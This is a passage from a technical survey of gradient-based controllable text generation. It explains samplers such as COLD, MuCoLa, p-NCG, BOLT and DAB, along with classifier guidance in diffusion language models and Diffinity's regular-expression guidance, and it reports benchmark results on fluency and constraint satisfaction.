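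Larger steps also work, and Kumar and colleagues built them into MuCoLa. When the text stops changing and meets all its thresholds, MuCoLa raises the step size over 40 steps to check whether the text has settled or is stuck. If the text stops changing while a threshold is still unmet, MuCoLa raises that requirement's multiplier at every step, instead of every twentieth, until the text changes. In the example, the pull toward B would have to grow by two thirds.

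But a gradient measured at A may not predict the energy at B. Suppose the energy at a distance s along the line from A to B is −3s + 4s², and B is at s = 1. The slope at A is −3, which with a step size of 0.1 gives the step of 0.3 above. B's energy would be 3 lower than A's if the slope stayed constant, but it is 1 higher, so a step large enough to reach B makes the text worse.

COLD has a different problem on the same curve because it converts its vectors to tokens only at the end. Its small steps add up instead of being cancelled, and they lead to the lowest point on the curve, at s = 0.375, where the energy is −0.56. That point is a blend of 62.5 per cent A and 37.5 per cent B, and no token has that embedding. Rounding to A raises the energy back to 0, so the improvement is lost.

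### Words that COLD's filter removes

COLD's final step chooses only among GPT-2's k most likely tokens at each position, even if another token scores higher in the draft. Qin and colleagues set k to 2 for filling in stories and to 5 for their other tasks.

Suppose the draft's highest logits after "The dog caught the" are 9 for "frisbee", 6 for "ball" and 5 for "stick", but GPT-2's two most likely tokens are "ball" and "stick". COLD chooses only between those two, so it outputs "ball", which has the higher logit. "Frisbee" is discarded however large its lead, even though 2,000 gradient steps produced that lead. The rest of the draft was optimised to follow "frisbee", so the later words may no longer fit.

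The results for different values of k show this loss. When Qin and colleagues raised k from 2 to 10 in the story task, the rating for how well the sentence fitted the ending rose from 2.88 to 3.09. GPT-2 can't take the ending into account when it lists its k candidates. Raising k beyond 10 brought no further gain, probably because the text became less fluent.

Adding the required words to GPT-2's list solves the problem for "frisbee", but nobody can list every word that would make a text positive. In a sentiment test, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) found in *BOLT* that COLD's outputs had the intended sentiment only 61 per cent of the time, even according to the classifier that steered them. Half the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a method that ignored the request would score about 50 per cent. MuCoLa, which has no such filter, scored 93 per cent. The filter may explain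 part of the gap, but the two methods differ in other ways.

### Do these methods sample from their target?

COLD and MuCoLa are meant to be Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods. An MCMC method makes a long series of random changes to a draft, each depending only on the current draft, with rules chosen so that every text eventually appears as often as the target distribution requires. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that neither procedure converges to the distribution defined by its energy function, although the COLD and MuCoLa papers say that they do.

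COLD's error comes from rounding. Suppose "water" and "beer" have the same energy, so they should be equally likely. COLD's vectors end up near each of them equally often, but "beer" has close neighbours, such as "booze" and "hooch", and some of the vectors near "beer" round to those words instead. If the three words share that region equally, "beer" appears a third as often as "water".

MuCoLa errs because it uses only the slope of the energy at the tokens, never the energy itself. For example, one energy function might be 0 everywhere between tokens A and B, while another rises from 0 at A to 2 at B but is flat at both ends (such as 6s² − 4s³, where s goes from 0 at A to 1 at B). Both functions have zero slope at both tokens, so MuCoLa spends half its time at each token under either function. That is correct for the first function, but under the second, B should appear only 12 per cent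 of the time.

Du and colleagues measured the errors on a toy language model with two tokens and texts of five tokens, where they could calculate the probability of each of the 32 possible texts. The distribution of a simplified COLD was far from the target. MuCoLa's distribution came close for some step sizes but never matched the target exactly. They suggest this closer match may be why MuCoLa usually does better than COLD in practice. They then drew 20-token texts from ordinary GPT-2 with the samplers, with no added requirement. MuCoLa's average energy fell at first but levelled off above that of genuine GPT-2 samples.

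### Adding a correction step

The standard way to fix a biased MCMC method is the Metropolis–Hastings test. The method proposes a change from the current text x to a new text x′, then accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{q(x')\,T(x \mid x')}{q(x)\,T(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here q is the target distribution, and T(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. If the method rejects the proposal, it keeps x. The test compares the actual energies of the two texts, which MuCoLa never does. It also corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. The unknown constant Z cancels.

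The test can't be added to MuCoLa because nobody can compute its T. MuCoLa moves to a token whenever the noisy vector lands closer to that token's embedding than to any other, so T is the total probability of landing in the region where that holds. Computing it would require integrating over that region in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more.

Du and colleagues avoid the integral by choosing among tokens directly. Their sampler, p-NCG, gives every token v in the vocabulary a probability of being proposed at position n:

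$$T(v \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_n E(x)\cdot(e_v - e_{x_n}) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert e_v - e_{x_n}\rVert_p^p\right)$$

The first term favours tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the energy, and the second penalises tokens that are far from the current one, where the prediction is unreliable. The step size α sets the strength of the penalty. The sampler can propose tokens for all positions in parallel.

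With the energy −3s + 4s² and α = 1, p-NCG proposes moving from A to B 73 per cent of the time, so it doesn't get stuck as MuCoLa does. From B, it proposes moving back to A 88 per cent of the time. If it accepted every proposal, it would spend 45 per cent of its time at B, but the target is 27 per cent because B's energy is 1 higher than A's. The acceptance test corrects this by accepting every move to A but only 44 per cent of moves to B, which brings the time at B down to the target.

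Smaller steps could almost replace the test in this example, but they would make the sampler far too slow. With α = 0.05, p-NCG without correction would spend close to 27 per cent of its time at B, but would leave A only about once in 4,900 steps. Du and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds for all energy functions of this quadratic kind. As the step size shrinks, the uncorrected sampler approaches the target, but the time it needs grows exponentially.

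They also built a second sampler, GwL, which changes one position at a time and always proposes a different token. Their best results came from starting with p-NCG, which can replace many words of a random draft at once, and switching to GwL once sentences had formed. The table compares the samplers on writing restaurant reviews for a given type of food and on writing positive or negative text. SVS, a 2023 sampler, was also designed to correct the rounding error, but it leaves out scaling factors because they are infeasible to compute.

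| | Topic: success | Topic: perplexity | Sentiment: success | Sentiment: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% | 5.1 | 55% | 21.3 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 57% | 24.3 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 66% | 85.7 |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 | 84% | 32.7 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 92% | 39.0 |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 99% | 5.2 | 96% | 23.6 |

The combined sampler had the highest success rates, and its perplexity was close to that of plain GPT-2. Du and colleagues had not assumed this result, since a biased sampler could be faster or could happen to compensate for a poor energy function. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MuCoLa because they ran it with a fixed classifier weight instead of the thresholds it was designed for.

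Even the corrected samplers missed the requested attribute in 1 to 8 per cent of texts, and some misses are expected because the target distribution allows them. A third task required the sentence to contain three given tokens at given positions. Every sampler succeeded every time because it never changed those positions. The combined sampler's sentences had a perplexity of 55, compared with 57 for the original human-written sentences and 95 for MuCoLa's.

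### BOLT: biases on left-to-right scores

BOLT gives up revising all positions independently. GPT-2 writes the whole text from left to right, but at each position t BOLT adds an adjustable bias to its logits:

$$\text{score}_t(v) = \text{logit}_t(v) + w_t\, b_t(v), \qquad w_t = 1 - \frac{t}{L}$$

Here b<sub>t</sub>(v) is the bias for token v, and L is the length of the text. BOLT takes the highest-scoring token at every position. When the text is complete, it computes the energy and adjusts the biases by gradient descent, using the straight-through estimator to pass the gradient through the choice of tokens. GPT-2 then generates the text again. BOLT repeats these steps until the text meets the requirement or it reaches its maximum number of rounds.

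BOLT doesn't lose small steps, because it adds them up in the biases. Suppose "dry" has a logit of 5 and "delicious" has 4, and each round raises the bias of "delicious" by 0.3. With a weight of 1, the text stays the same for three rounds. In the fourth, "delicious" reaches 5.2 and replaces "dry". GPT-2 then generates the rest of the text to follow "delicious", so the change doesn't leave unsuitable words after it.

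The weight w<sub>t</sub> decreases over the course of the text because changes to earlier positions already affect later ones. Halfway through, where the weight is 0.5, the same switch would take seven rounds.

In the sentiment test, BOLT generated 13.8 tokens per second, compared with 2.0 for COLD and 0.8 for MuCoLa. Human judges compared texts from BOLT, MuCoLa and Mix&Match, a sampler that uses no gradients, and chose BOLT's as the most fluent 74 per cent of the time. But they found the intended sentiment less often in BOLT's texts (57 per cent) than in MuCoLa's (65 per cent).

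BOLT is weaker when it has to include several words. On CommonGen, its outputs contained 99.2 per cent of the required words but had a perplexity of 34.6, against 25.9 for MuCoLa. COLD had the lowest perplexity, at 18.6, but about a fifth of its three-word sequences were repetitions. Liu and colleagues explain that several keywords take more rounds of adjustment, and that the growing biases disrupt GPT-2's normal writing. They list requirements with more than three keywords as a limitation.

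### DAB: proposing whole tokens

Pynadath and Zhang's Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing (DAB) also has the language model rewrite the text from left to right, but its biases are based on actual tokens. It starts from an ordinary greedy continuation and repeats two steps.

The first step uses the gradient to propose a token for every position. DAB differentiates the constraint score f with respect to the current text, which gives a slope for each possible token at each position. It then draws a bias token from these slopes:

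$$P(b_i = v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,v}}\right) \text{ if } v \neq x_i, \qquad P(b_i = x_i) \propto 1$$

The temperature τ is 0.1 in the experiments. Suppose the current token is A and the slopes are 0.3 for B and −0.1 for C. The weights for A, B and C are then 1, 20.1 and 0.37, so DAB proposes B 94 per cent of the time. Unlike MuCoLa, DAB doesn't have to move through the distance between A and B, so a small slope is enough to change the token.

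In the second step, the language model rewrites the text with a penalty on tokens that are far from the proposed ones:

$$x_i = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{v}\left(\text{logit}_i(v) - w_i\, r_i\, \lVert e_v - e_{b_i}\rVert^2\right)$$

The factor r<sub>i</sub> scales the penalties to match the overall size of the logits, and the weight w<sub>i</sub> decreases along the text, as in BOLT. If the proposed token is "delicious", words with similar embeddings get only a small penalty, so the model can output whichever fits the sentence. This helps fluency because the proposed tokens do not have to form a readable text, but a proposed word may not appear in the output.

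Like p-NCG, DAB uses gradients to choose among whole tokens, but it has no acceptance test and its proposals don't penalize distance. It also takes the highest-scoring token when rewriting instead of drawing one at random, and returns the text with the best constraint score it tried. In practice, it is therefore more of a guided search than an exact sampler.

Pynadath and Zhang tracked BOLT and DAB over 50 steps. BOLT changed fewer and fewer tokens per step, while DAB continued to change many and tried more different tokens at each position. DAB's perplexity stayed about level, but BOLT's got worse over the run, so BOLT has to stop early. Scaling BOLT's biases in the same way as DAB's didn't close the gap.

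DAB was also faster, at 23.2 tokens per second compared with 9.5 for BOLT. BOLT has to backpropagate through the whole left-to-right generation, because each bias also affects the tokens that follow. DAB avoids this by differentiating the score with respect to the finished text. The speed figures count a token again every time it is rewritten, so neither method produces finished text that fast. DAB also takes about twice as many steps as BOLT, so the total time is roughly the same.

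### The 2025 comparison

Pynadath and Zhang reran the earlier methods on three tasks. The keyword task had seven topics with four keywords each, and a text counted as a success if it contained at least one of its topic's keywords. Higher CoLA scores mean more grammatical text.

| | MuCoLa | COLD | BOLT | DAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keywords:** at least one included | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
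| Perplexity | 475.3 | 242.0 | 32.0 | 23.4 |
| CoLA score | 0.248 | 0.205 | 0.705 | 0.726 |
| **Toxicity:** texts judged toxic | 7.6% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Average maximum toxicity | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0.264 | 0.211 |
| Perplexity | 58.0 | 38.9 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| CoLA score | 0.691 | 0.667 | 0.830 | 0.806 |
| **Sentiment:** perplexity | 34.8 | 15.9 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| CoLA score | 0.681 | 0.731 | 0.874 | 0.860 |

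When required to include given keywords, MuCoLa and COLD did so every time but wrote mostly ungrammatical text. BOLT and DAB failed about one time in a hundred and were far more fluent. The published samples show the same difference. Given four military keywords, MuCoLa produced "a world of the great battlefield the powerful headquarters a torpedo". BOLT used "infantry" as a verb, while DAB wrote about officers in charge of modern infantry and logistics.

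MuCoLa's military sample contains all four keywords, while DAB's contains one. The test counts both as successes, although it is much easier to write a natural sentence around one keyword than around four. It therefore doesn't show how well DAB would do if every keyword were required, as in CommonGen.

To get good results from DAB on this task, Pynadath and Zhang also had to precede the text with an instruction to include the keywords. DAB proposes only tokens among the base model's 250 most likely at each position, so like COLD's filter it can exclude a required word. Naming the words in the prompt makes this less likely. The same instruction raised BOLT's success rate to 99.7 per cent but worsened its perplexity to 38.2, so the prompt alone doesn't explain DAB's fluency. The comparison doesn't include GPT-2 with the instruction but no steering, which would have shown how much the gradient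 added.

The perplexity figures depend heavily on the set-up. On a similar keyword task, Liu and colleagues reported 125 for MuCoLa, 16 for COLD and 9 for BOLT. These figures may differ from Pynadath and Zhang's partly because Pynadath and Zhang score the whole text, including the prompt. BOLT is more fluent than MuCoLa and COLD in both papers, but COLD goes from fairly good (16) to very poor (242), so the 242 is not a reliable measure of its fluency.

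The most toxic text for each prompt scored 0.211 on average with DAB and 0.264 with BOLT, but the share of texts judged toxic was 6.8 per cent with both. DAB seems to have made the worst outputs milder than BOLT did, without making toxic ones rarer. There is no result for unsteered GPT-2, so it is unclear how many texts would have been toxic without steering.

DAB's design can let such texts through in several ways. The bias is only a penalty, so a token to which the language model gives a high probability can still be chosen. The bias also weakens toward the end of the text, and in a 20-token text the nineteenth token gets 5 per cent of the full weight. After 20 rounds, DAB returns the best text it has found, even if that text is still toxic.

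## How do gradients steer diffusion language models?

COLD and MuCoLa revise a draft made of vectors, but they evaluate it with GPT-2, which was trained only on real tokens. A continuous diffusion language model generates all its text by revising such a draft, and it is trained on vectors at every level of noise. Adding a classifier's gradient to each revision takes only a small change. In tests on short texts, this controlled grammatical structure much better than FUDGE did. A recent variant, Diffinity, steers toward exact patterns such as a JSON format without training a classifier, but about a third of its JSON outputs still break the pattern.

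### From noise to text

To train a continuous diffusion model, researchers replace each token of a text with its embedding and add random noise. The network learns to predict the clean embeddings from the noisy ones. This is easy when the noise is light, because each noisy embedding is still close to the original. When the noise is heavy, the network can only predict an average over many possible texts.

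Generation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with a random vector at every position and repeats one step, often hundreds or thousands of times:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the whole draft at step t, not a single token, and t counts down to 0. The mean μ combines the current draft with the network's prediction of the clean text. ε is fresh random noise, and σ<sub>t</sub> sets how much of it the step adds.

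*Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023) introduced a model of this kind called PLAID. At each step, its network gives every position a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The predicted clean embedding is the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, as in PPLM's classifier version. The probabilities are spread over many tokens at first and concentrate on fewer as the noise falls. Tokens with similar embeddings become distinguishable later than tokens with very different ones, so the probabilities at a position might narrow to words for drinks well before they favor "beer" or "booze".

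Discrete diffusion models work on tokens throughout. A masked model starts with a placeholder at every position. At each step, it predicts tokens for all the remaining placeholders at once and fills in some of them. LLaDA, a widely used 8-billion-parameter model, fills the positions where its predicted tokens have the highest probability. A uniform-noise model starts with random tokens and can replace any of them repeatedly.

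### Classifier guidance and its scale

A diffusion model's score is the gradient of log p(x<sub>t</sub>), the direction in which a noisy draft becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule, steering toward an attribute adds the gradient of a classifier:

$$\nabla \log \tilde{p}(x_t \mid a) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \gamma\,\nabla \log p(a \mid x_t)$$

The guidance scale γ sets how strongly the classifier influences the output. A scale of 0 gives the unsteered model, 1 weights the classifier according to Bayes' rule, and a larger value raises the classifier's probability to a power greater than 1, as GeDi does.

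Like FUDGE's classifier, this one has to predict attributes of the finished text, but it works from a noisy draft. An ordinary sentiment classifier can't do this because it wasn't trained on noisy vectors, so researchers usually train a new classifier on noised examples. One exception is SSD-LM, which runs the diffusion over the vocabulary itself. According to the survey *Diffusion Models* (2022), this lets it use off-the-shelf classifiers without adapting them.

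In the sampler, guidance shifts the mean of each denoising step:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, t) + \gamma\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log p(a \mid x_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

The factor σ<sub>t</sub>² follows from Bayes' rule. An unsteered step draws from a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ<sub>t</sub>². If log p(a|x) is roughly linear near μ, with slope g, multiplying the curve by p(a|x)<sup>γ</sup> gives another bell curve of the same width, centred at μ + γσ<sub>t</sub>²g. In one dimension, with μ = 0.4, σ<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 and g = 0.8, setting γ = 1 moves the centre to 0.6 and γ = 2.5 moves it to 0.9.

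The straight-line approximation gets worse as the shift gets larger, but each step only needs to be roughly right because the next one recomputes the gradient. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), another survey, describes guidance as a repeated adjustment of the whole process.

With a scale above 1, outputs also don't follow the sharpened posterior exactly, even with a perfect classifier. The scale sharpens the distribution of noisy drafts at every step, which is not the same as sharpening the distribution of finished texts and then adding noise. Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* that multiplying distributions before adding noise gives a different result from multiplying them afterward.

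### Diffusion-LM

Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, applied classifier gradients to text diffusion. Their model, Diffusion-LM, has 80 million parameters and writes up to 64 tokens. After each denoising step, it adjusts the new draft with three gradient steps that increase

$$\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(a \mid x_{t-1})$$

The first term, for fluency, is highest at the mean μ that the diffusion model proposed, so it pulls the draft back toward μ when the classifier pushes it away. If the classifier's slope g is constant, the objective is highest at μ + σ<sub>t</sub>²g/λ. Doubling the weight λ therefore halves the shift from μ, so λ acts as the inverse of a guidance scale. Li and colleagues found the fluency term essential for readable text. Image models had normally taken one gradient step per denoising step without such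 a term.

Diffusion-LM also has to turn its final vectors into words. In early versions, these vectors often did not correspond clearly to a single word. Li and colleagues improved this by training the network to predict the clean embeddings directly at every noise level. During generation, Diffusion-LM can also replace each predicted embedding with the nearest word's embedding before adding the next round of noise. MuCoLa projects the draft itself in a similar way, but Diffusion-LM rounds only its prediction of the finished text.

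They trained the model on 50,000 restaurant reviews and tested five kinds of requirement. Each test used 200 targets and 50 samples per target. For comparison, they trained a left-to-right model from scratch with the smallest GPT-2 architecture and ran PPLM and FUDGE on it. They also compared against GPT-2 fine-tuned separately for each task.

| Requirement | Measure (%) | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
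|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a given fact, such as "Japanese food" | Texts containing it | 9.9 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Follow a sequence of parts of speech | Words that match | – | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Follow a syntax tree | Overlap with the tree (F1) | – | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Have a given phrase type at a given place | Phrases that match | – | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Have a given length | Texts within two words | – | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

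PPLM has results only for the first row because its classifier has no information about word positions. FUDGE does reasonably well on facts but poorly on structure. Once it writes a wrong part of speech, no continuation can match the target, so its classifier gives every next word a low score and no longer provides useful guidance. Diffusion-LM can adjust the rest of the sentence to compensate for an error. In one sample, it wrote a phrase one word too long but left out a conjunction, so the later phrases still fell in the right places.

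The parts-of-speech and syntax-tree scores give partial credit. A parts-of-speech score of 90 per cent means that nine words in ten match. If errors were independent, only 23 per cent of 14-token sentences would match throughout. Diffusion-LM's length control is nearly perfect, but it doesn't use a classifier, so that result is not evidence for gradient guidance.

Diffusion-LM had lower perplexity than FUDGE on every task except syntax trees. It can also be steered toward two requirements at once by adding the gradients of their classifiers. When the text had to state a fact and follow a syntax tree, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8 per cent on the fact and 74.8 per cent on the tree, compared with 61.7 and 15.4 per cent for FUDGE. Its text was less fluent than FUDGE's on this combined task, with a perplexity of 5.9 compared with 3.5.

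Diffusion-LM took seven times as long to generate text as ordinary left-to-right decoding, even with its denoising steps cut from 2,000 to 200. Guided generation was 1.5 times slower than FUDGE but 60 times faster than PPLM. The unsteered model predicted text less well than a comparable left-to-right model and took longer to train. Diffusion-LM's results are strong evidence that whole-text guidance helps with structure, but they come from short sentences on a narrow subject.

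### Guidance for discrete diffusion

In a discrete diffusion model, the draft consists of tokens or placeholders, so there is no vector to move a little way along a gradient. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, reweight the model's token probabilities instead. For position i and candidate token v, their rule is

$$\tilde{p}(x_i = v) \propto p(x_i = v \mid x_t)\; p(a \mid x_t \text{ with } v \text{ at position } i)^{\gamma}$$

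This repeats the multiplication from the "The chicken was" example at every position of the draft. It treats the positions within a step as independent, because otherwise the classifier would have to score every possible combination of tokens. *CtrlDiff* (2025) makes a similar approximation in a model that generates text in blocks.

This approximation can fail when the sampler changes several positions at once. Suppose the draft contains "very bad" and the goal is positive text. Changing "very" to "not" gives "not bad", and changing "bad" to "good" gives "very good". Either change alone improves the score, but if the sampler makes both in the same step, the result is "not good".

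Scoring every candidate separately is also slow, since a 64-token draft with a vocabulary of about 30,000 would need almost two million classifier evaluations per denoising step. Schiff and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses gradients to estimate the scores. It treats the tokens as numerical inputs to the classifier and computes all the slopes in one forward and one backward pass. If the slope for "delicious" is 1.5 higher than the slope for the current token, swapping in "delicious" raises the estimated probability of the attribute by a factor of e<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5. As in p-NCG and DAB, the gradient only ranks whole tokens, and its estimates can be wrong.

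Another weakness of masked models is that guidance can't correct a token once they have filled it in. Uniform-noise models allow such corrections, and Schiff and colleagues found this useful in a test on small molecules written as strings of symbols. Each method generated 1,024 strings, with the aim of maximising the number of rings in each molecule.

| | Valid new molecules | Average number of rings |
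|---|---|---|
| Guided uniform-noise model | 432 | 4.84 |
| Guided masked model | 86 | 4.75 |
| FUDGE, left to right | 104 | 4.89 |
| PPLM, left to right | 141 | 1.92 |

The guided uniform-noise model produced about four times as many valid new molecules as FUDGE, with almost the same number of rings. PPLM barely exceeded the original data's average of 1.74 rings. But the strings representing these molecules use only 40 different symbols, and although uniform-noise models can revise tokens, they are less competitive on ordinary language. On a large English corpus, Schiff and colleagues report a perplexity of 31.3 for the uniform-noise model, 27.0 for the masked one and 22.3 for a left-to-right model.

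Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, in which the model predicts the text once with the user's condition and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This method involves no classifier gradient. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested it in *Commitment Before Realization*, using LLaDA's instruction-tuned version on 13 kinds of task, with 200 prompts for each. Every kind included some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that did worse with it and some that failed either way.

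### PLAID's token guidance

PLAID estimates token probabilities from a noisy draft, so it can serve as its own classifier for simple requirements. Gulrajani and Hashimoto call this token guidance. To require a word at a given position, they follow the gradient of the probability that PLAID assigns to it at that position. For a phrase, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens. To exclude something, they use one minus its probability. In one sample, the text had to contain "Donald" but not "Trump", and PLAID wrote about a former Senate aide named Donald V. Davis.

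When a word may appear at any position, token guidance adds up its probabilities across all positions. This sum is only a rough guide to whether the word will appear. If the word has a probability of 1/64 at each of 64 positions, the sum is 1, the same as when one position is certain to contain it, but texts sampled from those 1/64 probabilities would include the word only about 63 per cent of the time. The sum can also keep rising once the word is certain to appear, so the gradient pushes towards repeating it.

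PLAID, which has 1.3 billion parameters, predicts text better than the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 but worse than the 345-million-parameter version. Gulrajani and Hashimoto estimate that PLAID models need about 64 times as much computation as left-to-right models to reach the same quality. Later work on this approach includes *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) and *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026).

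### Diffinity: calculating the probability of a valid text

Diffinity, which Kim and colleagues built on PLAID, extends token guidance to regular expressions. A regular expression describes a set of strings. For example, `c(a|u)t` describes "cat" and "cut". At each denoising step, Diffinity calculates the probability that a text drawn from PLAID's current token probabilities would match the expression. It then uses the gradient of this probability's logarithm in the guidance formula, in place of the usual learned classifier.

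Suppose the draft has three positions and each token is one letter. PLAID gives "c" a probability of 0.7 at the first position. At the second, it gives "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5, and at the third it gives "t" 0.5. The probability of a match is the sum over the two valid strings:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.105 + 0.175 = 0.28$$

The gradient shows which letters need to become more likely. The slope for each logit is the token's probability given a valid result minus its current probability, as in the toy example with three words. Every valid string starts with "c" and ends with "t", so both letters have a probability of 1 among valid strings, and their slopes are 0.3 and 0.5. Among the same strings, "a" has a probability of 0.375 and "u" 0.625, so their slopes are 0.075 and 0.125. Guidance therefore pushes most strongly toward the final "t", the less likely of the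 two required letters, and doesn't force a choice between "cat" and "cut". Diffinity backpropagates these slopes through PLAID's network to find how to change the draft's vectors.

Longer texts can have far too many valid strings to list, so Diffinity converts the expression into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each token is read. In the example, the probability of having read a valid "c" is 0.7. After the second letter, the probability is 0.21 for "ca" and 0.35 for "cu". After the third, both lead to the accepting state, which has a total probability of 0.28. At each position, the calculation needs only the probability of each state, rather than every beginning that could have led to it.

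This works because PLAID's token probabilities are independent across positions. The chance of a "t" at position three is 0.5 regardless of the earlier letters, so all beginnings that lead to the same state can share one calculation. If the chance depended on those letters, Diffinity would have to handle each beginning separately, and the number of beginnings grows exponentially with length.

The result is exact for these independent probabilities, but not necessarily for the text the model would eventually write. Suppose PLAID is certain that a text will be either "cat" or "dog", with equal chances, and both are valid. The first letter is then "c" or "d", the second "a" or "o", and the third "t" or "g", each with a probability of 0.5. Diffinity would calculate a 25 per cent chance of a valid word because independent choices also allow strings such as "cog" and "dat". The slopes would be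 zero because the two words are equally likely, and random noise would have to break the tie. The error shrinks as denoising progresses and the draft settles on one text.

Real tokens also contain several letters, and a tokenizer can often divide the same string in more than one way. "Cat" might be split into "ca" and "t" or into "c" and "at". Diffinity's automaton accepts every division, since leaving one out would make the calculated probability too low.

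### What Diffinity achieved

Kim and colleagues tested Diffinity on 180 regular expressions, 70 for JSON formats and 110 for patterns in ordinary English, using texts of 64 tokens. They drew 20 samples for each English pattern and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate fluency out of 100. At the best guidance scale, 2.5, 92.9 per cent of the English texts satisfied their pattern on average.

| English pattern | Satisfied | Fluency |
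|---|---|---|
| A word at a given position from the start | 95.7% | 32.2 |
| A word at a given position from the end | 96.8% | 36.8 |
| Two words anywhere, in either order | 92.5% | 34.7 |
| Two words with exactly one, two or three words between them | 85.5% | 33.3 |
| Two words in a given order, any distance apart | 93.8% | 33.3 |
| At least one word of a given length | 95.0% | 43.3 |

PLAID's own token guidance can express only the first three patterns. It succeeded on these 59.4 per cent of the time, while Diffinity averaged 95 per cent at the same scale. Tokenization may explain part of the difference, because these patterns concern whole words and PLAID's guidance works on tokens. Guidance from classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained for the same expressions almost never produced a valid text.

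For JSON, the satisfaction rate was 68.4 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for GPT-2 Large with a decoder that blocks invalid tokens. The rate depended heavily on the guidance scale, and at a scale of 1.0 only 30.4 per cent of outputs were valid. In theory, a specification shouldn't need a higher scale, because a finished text's probability of meeting it is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power doesn't change it. Kim and colleagues suggest that JSON is far from what PLAID learned to write, so drafts drift toward invalid text unless the guidance is strong.

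As the guidance scale rose from 1.0 to 2.5, perplexity improved from 73.6 to 60.0, but fluency ratings fell from 39.4 to 35.8, compared with 46.0 for unguided PLAID. Perplexity again failed to reflect a loss of quality that showed up in a different judge's ratings. The perplexity figures appear to come from the English patterns, not from JSON, and they cover only the texts that satisfied their pattern.

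Guidance preserved some of the model's preferences. In one test, Diffinity had to begin a sentence with either "It" or a second opening, which was made longer and less likely across trials. When the second opening was "The", 169 outputs began with it and 30 with "It". The counts were 5 and 176 for "The first", and 0 and 180 for "The first rule of Fight Club is". The larger Llama 3.1 model ranks the openings the same way, so Diffinity was not simply producing whichever valid opening was easiest to start.

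Diffinity usually takes two to three times as long as unguided PLAID. With the smallest automaton, which had 71,735 transitions between states, generating one text took 73.6 seconds instead of 33.3. Very large automata can need more memory than the model. The method doesn't apply directly to masked models such as LLaDA, which Kim and colleagues consider much stronger than PLAID.

The 68.4 per cent validity rate for JSON means that nearly a third of outputs were invalid, even under a lenient test. Kim and colleagues counted a text as valid if it contained suitable JSON anywhere, even with other text around it. The rate fell to 56.8 per cent when the JSON had to come first and be followed by an end-of-text marker, and to 33.6 per cent when only these markers could follow. PLAID rarely produces these markers without guidance, which makes the stricter formats harder to satisfy.

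The test set also left out some difficult schemas. Kim and colleagues started with 100 JSON schemas, then removed 10 that a regular expression couldn't describe and 20 whose automata were too large. Diffinity's failures on the remaining 70 were concentrated in certain schemas, including six for which it produced no valid output in ten attempts. If every attempt had the same 68.4 per cent chance of success, all ten attempts on a schema would fail only about once in 100,000 cases.

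## Why can the classifier be satisfied when the specification is not?

A trained classifier learns its score from examples, while a specification is a rule that a program can check. The two may agree on most text that resembles the training examples, but steering follows the gradient toward high scores even when it leads away from such text, so it can reach outputs that score well and still break the rule. In the clearest test of this, guidance raised a classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6, yet no output had the required JSON format and only about one in 44 matched the required English pattern.

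### A score that peaks in the wrong place

Suppose a classifier tells JSON from ordinary prose by giving a text one point for every brace, quotation mark and colon. The valid text `{"name": "Ann"}` scores 7. Most prose of that length scores 0 or 1, so a threshold of 4 would separate the two almost perfectly. But `{{"name"": "Ann"}}` scores 10, and it isn't valid JSON. A method that follows the slope of this score will keep adding braces and quotation marks, because the training data had no examples with too many of them.

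Real classifiers are much subtler, but high test accuracy can mislead in the same way. Accuracy measures how well the classifier sorts examples collected in advance. A steering method makes new examples and favours those with high scores, so false positives (texts that score high but lack the property) can be common in the output even if they are rare in the test set.

### The test with regular expressions

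Kim and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict whether a noisy PLAID draft would end up matching a given regular expression. All three received the expression and the current denoising step, but each received different information from the model.

| Classifier | Reads from the model | Trained parameters | AUC | English patterns satisfied | JSON satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Noisy draft, hidden vectors, token probabilities | 10.2 million | 0.81 | 2.27% | 0% |
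| Latent only | Noisy draft | 2.1 million | 0.74 | 1.45% | 0% |
| With backbone | Hidden vectors | 4.4 million | 0.79 | 0.14% | 0% |

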